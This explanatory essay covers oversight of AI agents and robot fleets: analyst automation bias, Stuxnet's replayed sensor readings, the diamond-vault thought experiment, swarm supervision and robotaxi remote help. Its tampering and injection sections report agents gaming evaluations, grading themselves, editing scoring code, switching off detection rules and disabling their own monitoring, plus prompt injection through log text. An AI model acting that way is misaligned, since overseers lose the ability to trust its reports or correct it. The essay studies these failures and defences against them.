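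The benchmark doesn't show what happens when the AI wrongly dismisses an attack, because it covered only escalated alerts, where a person had to validate a malicious finding. Virtualization Review treats the two groups' similar confidence ratings as a sign that analysts weren't relying too much on the AI. But people can be equally confident whether they have checked an answer or copied it. To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong, such as those in Bono's trial.

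Dropzone supported the project and is a corporate member of the association, which says the company did not influence the research. The random assignment makes the gain in speed fairly believable, at least for these two scenarios.

### What analysts do at work

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 during their normal work between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, typically what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

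Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted help understanding evidence and preferred to make the decision themselves. The record supports this as a description of what analysts asked for, but it is weaker evidence of what influenced them. When explaining commands, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so an analyst could receive a judgement without requesting one.

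The study also has no data on whether the answers or the analysts' decisions were correct. Participation was voluntary, and one person sent about 600 of the queries. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, so analysts had to paste in the material they wanted explained. This differs from supervising an agent that has already read the logs and reached a verdict.

Analysts who use such an agent do sometimes disagree with it, mostly when its verdict is "malicious". In the university security operations center that Banstola and colleagues studied, six analysts used the AI assistant on 108 tickets. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of the tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The two verdicts directly conflicted on seven tickets, and each time the assistant had labeled the ticket malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Judging from the published counts, analysts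 accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts.

All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But automation bias would produce the same pattern, and nobody independently checked those tickets. Banstola and colleagues find the analysts' edits reassuring about over-trust. The edits show that analysts read the reports, but a study without known attacks cannot show whether they would have caught a wrong dismissal. Analysts also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 tickets, so a supervisor who later read only the closed ticket would not see it.

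Interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggest why people stop checking an AI's verdicts. The researchers interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all gave over-reliance their highest risk rating, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. They said over-reliance came from inexperience, time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One manager said that when a tool works well for a while, people skip one review and then "skip it again and again".

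A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output themselves. The real number may be higher, since people have reason to overstate how careful they are. The researchers had also asked participants to rate five listed risks, one of which was over-reliance, and this probably drew attention to it. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about and how they explain it, but they can't measure how often over-reliance causes a missed attack.

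Online discussions suggest similar caution. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about AI in security work. People who had adopted these tools mostly described using them for low-risk tasks whose results were easy to check. The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts, and people who discuss new tools online may not be typical.

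### Explanations can help or persuade

An explanation might help a supervisor spot a bad verdict, or it might make that verdict more convincing. Some of the interviewed practitioners wanted reasons and sources to help them catch bad verdicts, while one warned that a model can argue plausibly for a wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task. This is a good argument for checkable claims, and it suggests that prose explanations of data nobody can inspect may do little good.

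Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

| Style | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display, such as a probability bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
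| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The prose was quick to read, but inexperienced participants tended to trust it too much. A statement of what would change the verdict, such as "if this address were not on a threat list, the alert would have low priority", took more time and effort, but it gave people a specific fact to question. The difference between the last two styles was not statistically significant.

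Rajhans warns that the sample is small. The study also had no group without explanations, and it doesn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. An explanation style could have scored well by persuading people to follow good advice, without helping them reject bad advice. The experiment is therefore more useful for choosing between displays than for deciding whether any of them prevents automation bias.

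### Keeping some judgements independent

The simplest precaution is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a cognitive forcing function and cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. It takes more time, so a company might require it only for serious decisions, such as whether to close an alert about the payroll server.

A company can also hide the verdicts for a sample of cases. The sample should mix flagged and dismissed alerts, because a reviewer who receives only dismissed ones can guess what the agent decided. The mix may also affect the reviewer's standards. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when an AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists reading a group with more cancers may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan abnormal. The control group's 83% came from queues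 in which a fifth of the emails were malicious, and where attacks are rare, reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

Planted cases give faster results than a random sample, which will seldom include either of the invented security agent's two daily misses. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on an AI. The security company could replay a known attack with a false "harmless" verdict attached and see whether the reviewer objects. If reviewers accept 14 of 30 such verdicts, their miss rate roughly matches that of Bono's informed analysts. The drill measures the reviewers, not the agent, and works best if they don't know which cases are tests.

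Reviewers who can't inspect the data still need some kind of report, and if the agent chose the evidence and wrote the explanation, its verdict may be obvious even when it is hidden. Separate software should therefore collect the evidence, using queries that someone wrote before the agent reached its verdict. Reviewers can then form an opinion from the results, although they and the agent may still depend on the same logs.

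## Whether the records themselves can be trusted

Hiding the agent's verdict protects a reviewer from being swayed by it, but not from bad records. Suppose the logging program on PAY-07, the payroll server, stops for two hours, and an attacker copies the salary files during that time. The day's summary will not mention the copying. The anomaly detector has no unusual traffic to score, the queries about attack servers and new accounts return zero, and a critic that searches the same logs finds nothing to object to. The agreement of all four methods may reassure the supervisor, but they agree because they rely on the same logs. To find the gap, the supervisor would need a query that checks whether any period is missing from the logs.

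### Four causes of bad records

A faulty sensor can produce a false reading like the one for the valve at Milford Haven. A worn or badly calibrated sensor is wrong whether or not anyone is checking it, so an engineer can find the fault by comparing its readings with those of another instrument.

Records can also go missing because a program crashes, a disk fills up or a company deletes old logs to save money. Even if every remaining record is true, a reviewer can wrongly assume that little happened during the gap.

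An outside attacker can delete records or supply false ones. Unlike a worn sensor, an attacker can learn which checks the company runs and prepare for them.

Finally, the agent's own actions can change what people measure, sometimes as a harmless side effect. When the security agent disconnects an infected machine, its logs may stop reaching the central store, so the machine looks healthy from then on. An agent told to reduce the number of alerts could switch off a noisy detection rule, and the count would fall even if the attacks continued. In both cases, nobody has broken into the logging system, and the agent may have had permission for every step. A company that keeps whichever agent produces the best numbers will tend to favour such behaviour, which is another route to deceptive inflation.

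Any of these causes can make the supervisor's screen show the same zero, but they need different responses. An engineer can replace a faulty sensor, whereas a falsified log probably means the company has an intruder.

### What the operators at Natanz saw

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges separated uranium gas. Langner (2013) analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two different attacks.

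The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Its code ran on the industrial controllers, between the sensors and the program that operated the valves. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose. The operators' screens showed the plant running normally. The software alarms received the same recorded values, and so did the plant's own protection program, which kept running but no longer controlled anything.

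The later attack, from 2009, raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. Langner found replayed readings only in the earlier attack, though many accounts place them in this one. The later code suspended the normal control program, which then stopped updating the speeds stored in the controller. A screen that displayed those speeds would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. It is unclear whether anyone at Natanz had such a screen.

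Staff could have noticed the discrepancy without relying on the displayed readings. According to Langner, they could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. An engineer could have found the suspended program with the controller's diagnostic tools. If the plant used Siemens monitoring software, an infected copy would have sent unusual network traffic every five seconds.

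The falsification of the pressure readings may also have been detectable from the readings themselves. A 21-second loop repeats about 171 times an hour, while real pressure readings usually have small random variations that do not repeat exactly. A program could have looked for repeated stretches, although an attacker who expected this could add new variation to each loop. The test would not work for rotor speed, where a constant value is normal.

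Broken centrifuges were another clue, but an ambiguous one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, a major problem in one module of the plant directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of centrifuges. Eleven cascades of 164 hold about 1,800 centrifuges, so up to about 45 failures in three months would have been normal. From a much higher count, the operators could have concluded that something was wrong, but not that their screens were false. Langner argues that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, which would have looked like poor engineering, rather than all break at once.

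How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. No outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and Langner accepts that the problems reported in 2009 could have had another cause. The code is good evidence of what the attackers could make the operators see, but not of how many centrifuges they destroyed.

### The diamond in the vault

Stuxnet's creators set out to deceive the operators. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how false readings could arise without an outside attacker. In its thought experiment, an AI controls a vault full of machinery that protects a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, and carries out the one whose predicted video people rate most highly.

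Some sequences of actions stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. People cannot follow the more complicated sequences, and the videos look equally good, so their ratings don't favor keeping the real diamond over making the video show one. If the AI searches widely enough, it can find a plan that only looks successful on camera, even without any intent to deceive.

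Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras, perhaps to watch one another, is a sensible remedy, but they don't want to rely on it because a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats every camera. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

One proposal is to ask the AI what happened instead of relying on the camera. A model that predicts an altered camera will show a diamond must in some sense contain the information that someone altered the camera. Developers could train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the prediction model's internal calculations. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated cases.

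Two kinds of reporter would pass that training. The *direct translator* converts what the prediction model has inferred into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. When people understand the situation, both give the same answers. If the diamond is gone but an altered camera still shows it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training answers contained human mistakes, the human simulator would score better than the direct translator because it would reproduce them.

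Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in this method rules out the human simulator, not that training would always produce it. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and they tested their ideas on simplified models of how an AI might reason. An actual system might be more honest than the human simulator. Still, the invented security agent's correct answers about logs that analysts have checked are only weak evidence that it would report a falsified log they could not check.

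### Measurement tampering as a research problem

The vault later became an experiment. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, defined *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements to create the appearance of a good result without achieving it. They built four sets of examples, each with several measurements and a true answer that the detection methods could not use:

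| Examples | Measurements | What should be true | How well detection worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs that act on a vault | The contents' shine, hardness and printed description | The diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | The company has the money | The best method helped but was far from perfect |
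| Instructions for rewriting a text | Positive emotion, predictions and film references in the result | The original text met a certain condition | The best method helped but fell well short |
| Computer programs | Test cases | The program is correct | No method was much better than the simple ones |

In one vault example, the thief removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description. All three measurements are still positive. In one programming example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. It passes both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

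The researchers gave each method a *trusted* set, where the measurements always matched the truth, and an *untrusted* set, where they sometimes did not. They then measured how often each method scored a real success higher than a fake one. Guessing would do this half the time.

One of the better methods used failed tampering. If the shine measured in the vault is right but the hardness is wrong, somebody may have tried to fake the diamond and failed. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise such cases from a language model's internal activity, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This works only if successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model. Two of the four datasets contained no strong evidence of failed attempts, which made them less realistic.

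The paper is inconsistent about the vault results. In the main text, the four best methods fall well short of a classifier trained on the true answers, but in the summary table they come close to it. The models were also small even for 2023, and the researchers wrote the tampering themselves instead of finding it in an AI's behaviour. The benchmark is now most useful as a clear statement of the problem.

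Before the benchmark appeared, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* had returned to the diamond and its cameras and proposed another approach to detection, which looks for unusual activity inside the model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later tried many versions of this technique. Some versions worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers suggest using the technique only where mistakes would do little harm.

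Researchers can now study bad behaviour that they did not script. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models 38 research tasks without asking them to cheat. The models exploited the evaluation in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks, where they often controlled both the experiment and the report, but in only 2.9% of attempts at narrower programming tasks. On one certification task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. These figures include exploiting lax scoring rules as well as falsifying measurements, so they overstate how often agents tampered with records. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

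Agents have also weakened monitoring outside research benchmarks. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had done this to its internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that when agents rewrite the software around them, later versions inherit each change. A change that weakens a check can therefore outlast the task that led to it, and such changes can build up.

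### When a log contains instructions

A log can also mislead a language model even when every record is accurate. Logs contain text that outsiders wrote, such as the name of a file they sent or the words they typed into a form. *LogJack* (2026) notes that applications commonly record a user's input when it causes an error. A language model receives its instructions and the logs as one stream of text, so it may treat words in a log as instructions. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

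*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested it on three security tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Summaries were substantially more vulnerable than verdicts or recommended repairs, possibly because a verdict must be one of a few words, while a summary can contain almost anything. The result may not hold for newer models, but it is a concern for supervisors who rely mainly on summaries.

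Protecting the log from alteration does not help when an outsider's text in it misleads the agent, because nobody has altered the log. Ordinary software that counts records is much less exposed, since the wording of the records does not change the count. A language model used as a critic may be influenced by the same passage as the agent. A model that reads outsiders' text is therefore safer if it cannot disconnect machines without approval from separate software.

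### Why a second sensor may add little

Adding a separate sensor is the simplest defence, but its benefit depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. Suppose a tank's sensor misses 1% of dangerous pressures, or 100 in 10,000. If a second sensor of the same quality fails independently, both miss only 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a technician who calibrates them with the same faulty tool. That cause hides the danger in 10 of 10,000 cases. Each sensor also fails on its own in about 90 cases, and the two do so together in about 0.8:

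both fail = 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

The second sensor still helps, but the pair misses about 11 times as many dangers as it would if the sensors failed independently. The table gives the number of dangers missed in 10,000 cases.

| Share of failures with a common cause | One sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 100 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
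| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If 10% of the sensors' failures have a shared cause, adding a third identical sensor makes almost no difference. A different kind of gauge would help more, even if it were less reliable. If the first sensor missed 1% of dangers and the gauge missed 5%, but they shared no cause of failure, both would miss the same danger only 5 times in 10,000.

An attacker can push the common share close to 100%. At Natanz, the attackers had to deceive several groups of pressure sensors, and Langner notes that the same tactic worked on all of them because they used the same products and logic. A security team could count PAY-07's traffic at a network router as well as on the server, so that an intruder who controls the server controls only one of the counts. But if both counts pass through the same central store, a fault there can still affect both.

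If the company distrusts the agent itself, it can keep one sensor's readings out of the agent's data and scoring. The agent then gains nothing by making those readings look good. This assumes that the agent cannot find out about the sensor or affect it by accident. The protection also weakens once managers use the sensor's readings to choose between agents, because they will favour agents that look good on that sensor too.

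### Physical cross-checks

Physical cross-checks, such as comparing the flow into a tank with the flow out, work only if an attacker cannot falsify all the connected readings consistently. At Natanz, the attackers blocked the outlets of a cascade. The true readings, critically high pressure at the feed and critically low pressure at the outlets, would have raised an alarm and shut the feed valves, so the attackers had to falsify those too. The cross-check made the attack harder but could not reveal it once the attackers supplied every reading. Weighing the uranium that left the cascade might have revealed it, if the attack lasted long enough to make a noticeable difference.

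*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested methods for detecting false readings from sensors that count people in a city. Detectors that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse when the false readings agreed across several sensors. A physical check can still find such readings if they imply, for example, that more people left a closed street than entered it. For simpler attacks, adding physical constraints improved only slightly on the best recent detectors. Every method was late to detect an error that grew slowly over thirty days, because at any hour the error was smaller than the normal variation.

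### Logs that nobody can rewrite

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Software can make changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the fingerprints of all later entries. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so someone must regularly store the latest one where the intruder cannot reach it.

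This protects a record only after it enters the log. The log will preserve a faulty sensor's readings unchanged, and it will still lack any event that no program recorded.

Timestamps can help detect old data presented as new. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a system that interprets wireless signals, attaches a cryptographic proof to each decision and ties it to a particular period. The system rejected all the old decisions that the researchers resubmitted. If the sensors at Natanz had signed each reading with the time, a program outside the infected controllers could have rejected the 21-second loop. Signatures would not have exposed a badly calibrated sensor, though, because it would have signed its false readings too.

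### Separating action from record-keeping

Companies often don't let the employee who makes payments keep the accounts. Similarly, the security agent could have permission to disconnect machines but not to edit logs, change alert thresholds or calculate its own false-negative rate.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this separation on agents whose task was to improve a machine-learning program. The agents could edit the program that calculated the score because it was in their workspace. In about half of the runs, they tried to change how it calculated or reported the score, although they had not been told to cheat. Calculating the score with a clean copy outside the workspace stopped these edits from having any effect, but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

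The result is good evidence that the defence works but weak evidence of how often agents tamper. Both language models were small, and any edit to the scoring program, however clumsy, counted as an attempt. Two agent designs each ran half of the episodes, so a rate of about 50% could mean that one design nearly always edited the program and the other hardly ever did.

The study also included scripted attacks. Protecting the score did not stop an attack from reading the test answers during training, and blocking access to the answers did not stop it from changing the score. Only using both protections prevented both problems. The security company has the same problem with planted attacks, because an agent that cannot edit the results could still do well by reading the list of which attacks were planted.

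Separating the records from the agent depends on permissions that work and on a trustworthy administrator or program controlling the records. Actions the agent is permitted to take can also still affect what gets recorded. When the agent disconnects the server PAY-07, separate software should record the time and mark the data that the server stops sending as missing, so that nobody mistakes the gap for a clean result.

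## One supervisor and many robots

A fleet supervisor can have accurate records from every robot and still not know what the fleet is doing. Suppose four warehouse robots meet at a crossing, and each waits for the robot on its right to move. Each camera shows another robot standing still, which is ordinary in a warehouse. No robot is faulty and every picture is easy to understand, but none of the four will ever move. To see the problem, the supervisor has to combine four pictures from the same moment. A fleet of 100 robots has 4,950 pairs that might get in each other's way.

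DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran into this problem in OFFSET, a programme to develop swarms of drones and wheeled robots for cities. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes how hard it is to launch 250 vehicles from a small area when satellite positioning gives only their approximate locations. The vehicles blocked one another and could not complete their tasks. A drone that stops because another is in its path is behaving correctly, but enough stopped drones can delay the whole mission.

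### How many robots one person can handle

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to measure a robot's autonomy. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to that level. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can effectively control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

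fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other six work, and the next one needs help just as the supervisor finishes.

That works only if no two robots need help at once. It also leaves the supervisor no spare time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, with exponential distributions, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 32 seconds before help begins, and the supervisor is busy 81% of the time. With five robots, the supervisor is busy 64% of the time, but a robot that needs help still waits 16 seconds on average.

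Robots wait much longer for help when their failures share a cause than when they fail independently. If a network failure stops 100 robots at once and each needs 20 seconds of help, the last one waits 33 minutes. A longer neglect time would not shorten that wait, because the network failure stops every robot.

Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

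A robot may wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. If these waits add up to 40 seconds, fan-out falls from seven to three. Fan-out also falls to three if the original 20 seconds covered only giving a command and the supervisor needs another 40 seconds to work out what happened.

They applied the new formula to an experiment in which people supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated version, where people stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. These figures are upper limits from a model, so they do not establish how many drones a person could supervise in practice.

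The formula also assumes that the robots are independent. At the crossing, moving one robot could free all four or, if it went the wrong way, block a fifth, and a single interaction time can't represent both results.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

OFFSET held its last field exercise in November 2021 at an urban training site on Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker belonged to one of the two teams that brought swarms. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), they conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

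The swarm's commander worked in a closed room, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. The commander mostly chose tasks, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. A prepared mission plan could launch dozens of vehicles at once. One person directed the swarm, but other team members changed batteries and watched for safety problems.

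In the measured shifts with a single commander, the number of vehicles in use passed 100 only when simulated ones were included. On 16 November, for example, one commander had 91 real vehicles and sent out 103 different vehicles after 30 simulated ones were added. The simulated vehicles could not block one another, so they added to the count without adding to the congestion. The largest shift had 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, intended to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

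Adams and colleagues measured workload with a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a workload estimate out of 100, with 60 or higher counting as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, reached that level.

That is encouraging, but it comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. Because the headset ruled out an eye tracker, the researchers estimated visual workload from an existing model of one person supervising a single large drone, although watching the display was a major part of this job. Low workload also does not prove good supervision, since a commander who fails to notice a stuck vehicle has less to do.

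The timing of the overload suggests that working out the state of the swarm could be as demanding as directing it. Some of the overload came when a commander issued many commands in a row. But the highest estimate on 16 November came while the commander was trying to find out which drones were still blocked, and whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been put out of action by simulated enemies. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. The longest of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, when the network kept failing and the team was restarting its systems with 30 simulated vehicles.

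The researchers also asked the commanders to rate their own workload about every ten minutes. On 17 November, a distraction prevented the only rating due during a period of high estimated workload. Self-ratings can therefore miss the periods when workload is high.

The commanders could not see the vehicles directly. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Vehicles inside buildings had no contact at all. One commander said "We were flying blind" about sending out vehicles when the displayed positions were at least half a minute old.

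On 17 November the display stopped receiving telemetry just as a mission began in strong wind. Some of the older drones started falling almost immediately. Teammates outside knew about the failure and urged the commander to recall the rest, but the commander could not send the order until telemetry returned. The recall began about six minutes after the launch.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Companies now run large fleets on public roads. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. All seven use people to help vehicles in unusual situations, but the work differs:

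| Company | What starts a session | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A request from the truck | Give information or advice |
| Waymo | A request from the car | Answer questions and suggest a path |
| Motional | A request from the car, with a proposed plan | Approve the plan or suggest another |
| Zoox | A request from the car | See what the car detects and intends to do, then suggest a path |
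| Tesla | A request from the car or a rider | Advise, change the route or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph |

Waymo's figure of about 70 staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles is the clearest public staffing number, though the company keeps its official ratio of staff to vehicles confidential. The website Human Progress argues from this number that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human help. It also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

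The staffing number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of requests staff can handle depends on how long each one takes. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds and staff are busy 70% of the time. Seventy people could then answer 5,880 requests an hour. Waymo's cars drive a total of roughly 24,000 miles an hour, so each car could request help about every four miles. If each request took ten minutes, the same staff could handle only one about every 80 miles. Waymo states in its letter that interactions typically last seconds, that requests per mile have fallen, and that the cars resolve most requests before anyone replies. Without the number of requests, outsiders cannot tell how much help the cars need.

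Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at avoiding such obstacles, but these are shares, so the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

A team sized for an average hour may also be too small when many cars need help at once. A power cut that knocks out a city's traffic lights might produce hundreds of requests within a minute. If 500 cars sent requests to 70 staff at the same time and each request took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about three and a half minutes. If each request took five minutes, the last car would wait 35 minutes.

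According to its letter, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. This keeps the fleet within the staff's capacity when demand rises gradually, but it helps less in a sudden emergency, because the cars are already on the road.

The companies also design their vehicles to stay safe if nobody responds. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull off the road. That is a good rule for one vehicle, but if hundreds of cars in one district stop at the same time, they could block an ambulance even though each has stopped safely. Someone would have to look at the whole district to see the danger.

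### Answering a robot and monitoring it

Waymo says explicitly that its remote staff answer requests from its cars but do not watch the cars for mistakes. This distinction matters more than the ratio of staff to cars. When a car requests help, the person knows where to look and what kind of decision to make, whereas someone monitoring the cars has to notice the problem first. One person can therefore handle requests from far more cars than they could watch.

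But answering questions only helps with problems that the car's software detects. A car that misreads a road sign with high confidence may never ask for help, just as a security agent that wrongly dismisses an attack may not report it. A car also might not ask for help when 40 others have chosen the same narrow street.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long a robot can work alone and how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people handled. Suppose a robot can work alone for 120 seconds, but a cautious supervisor returns to it after 60. With 20 seconds per visit, fan-out is four instead of seven. An overconfident supervisor who returns after 180 seconds leaves the robot without help for the last 60. If the car itself asks for help, the supervisor no longer has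 to make this estimate, but the car's software must detect when help is needed.

A robot that asks for help can also get a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that the software is not a complete safeguard, though one case cannot establish how often such failures happen. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the worker's lack of a US driving licence played a part, but gives no evidence of either.

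A company could look for mistakes that produce no request by having people watch a random sample of ordinary driving. If Waymo's cars average 20 mph, watching 1% of their driving would occupy about 12 people at a time. A large company could afford this, and it would help estimate how often single cars make mistakes. But each reviewer would be watching one car, so spotting problems that involve many cars would require a different kind of view.

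### Showing the group or only the exceptions

A group-level display shows the fleet as a whole instead of each robot. In the OFFSET system, vehicles on the same task shared a colour, and the commander could always see how many drones and ground robots were available. The commander could point at a vehicle to see its details. This summary makes a large swarm manageable but omits information, so a commander can't tell from a count of 49 available drones that three of them are hovering over the same roof.

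*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which heat maps and similar displays reduced workload, though operators often still needed to see individual robots to diagnose faults. In the paper's own experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. When a clip had eight more drones than the one before, participants were less accurate than when the swarm size stayed constant. After a small decrease, they tended to report a higher workload than if the swarm had been smaller all along.

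The results for small changes were modest, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could often detect a lost drone automatically. Still, the experiments suggest that a supervisor's capacity depends partly on what they were handling a moment earlier, a factor the fan-out formula omits.

A group display can also show which robot each waiting robot is waiting for, which no camera shows. If the display drew these links as arrows, the four robots at the crossing would form a closed loop, which the supervisor could recognise at once. However, this works only if the designers thought of deadlocks in advance. A display of average speed, for example, would barely change if four robots in 100 stopped.

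*Exception-based supervision* shows the supervisor only the robots that have crossed some limit. This saves attention, but it can hide a problem made up of small, normal events. Suppose a warehouse raises an alert when a robot is delayed by more than 30 seconds. If 60 robots each lose 20 seconds in the same aisle, the supervisor gets no alert, although the fleet has lost 20 minutes of work. Lowering the limit would cause more false alarms. A separate limit on the total delay in each aisle would catch the problem, though the supervisor would still have to find which robot started it.

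Detecting robots that stop reporting requires a separate rule. When an OFFSET vehicle lost contact, the system logged no telemetry from it, so a rule that looked only for unusual readings would not have flagged it. The commander's display therefore showed whether each vehicle's telemetry was up to date.

Adding supervisors makes it easier to oversee many robots, but the supervisors' commands can then interact. In the OFFSET shift with two commanders, they split their team's half of the site. One reported a lower workload than usual, while the other reported a higher one, partly because it was hard to tell whether events near the boundary between their areas came from their own commands or their colleague's.

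## What counts as human oversight when a person sees only reports

Suppose the security agent asks permission to erase PAY-07, the payroll server, because it has found malicious software there. The supervisor reads a one-page report, finds it convincing and clicks "Approve". A person has made the final decision, but a sceptic could argue that nobody has overseen anything:

1. To oversee an agent, a person must be able to detect its errors.
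2. To detect its errors, the person needs access to the evidence it acted on.
3. The supervisor has no access to that evidence.
4. So the supervisor's approval is a formality.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of them.

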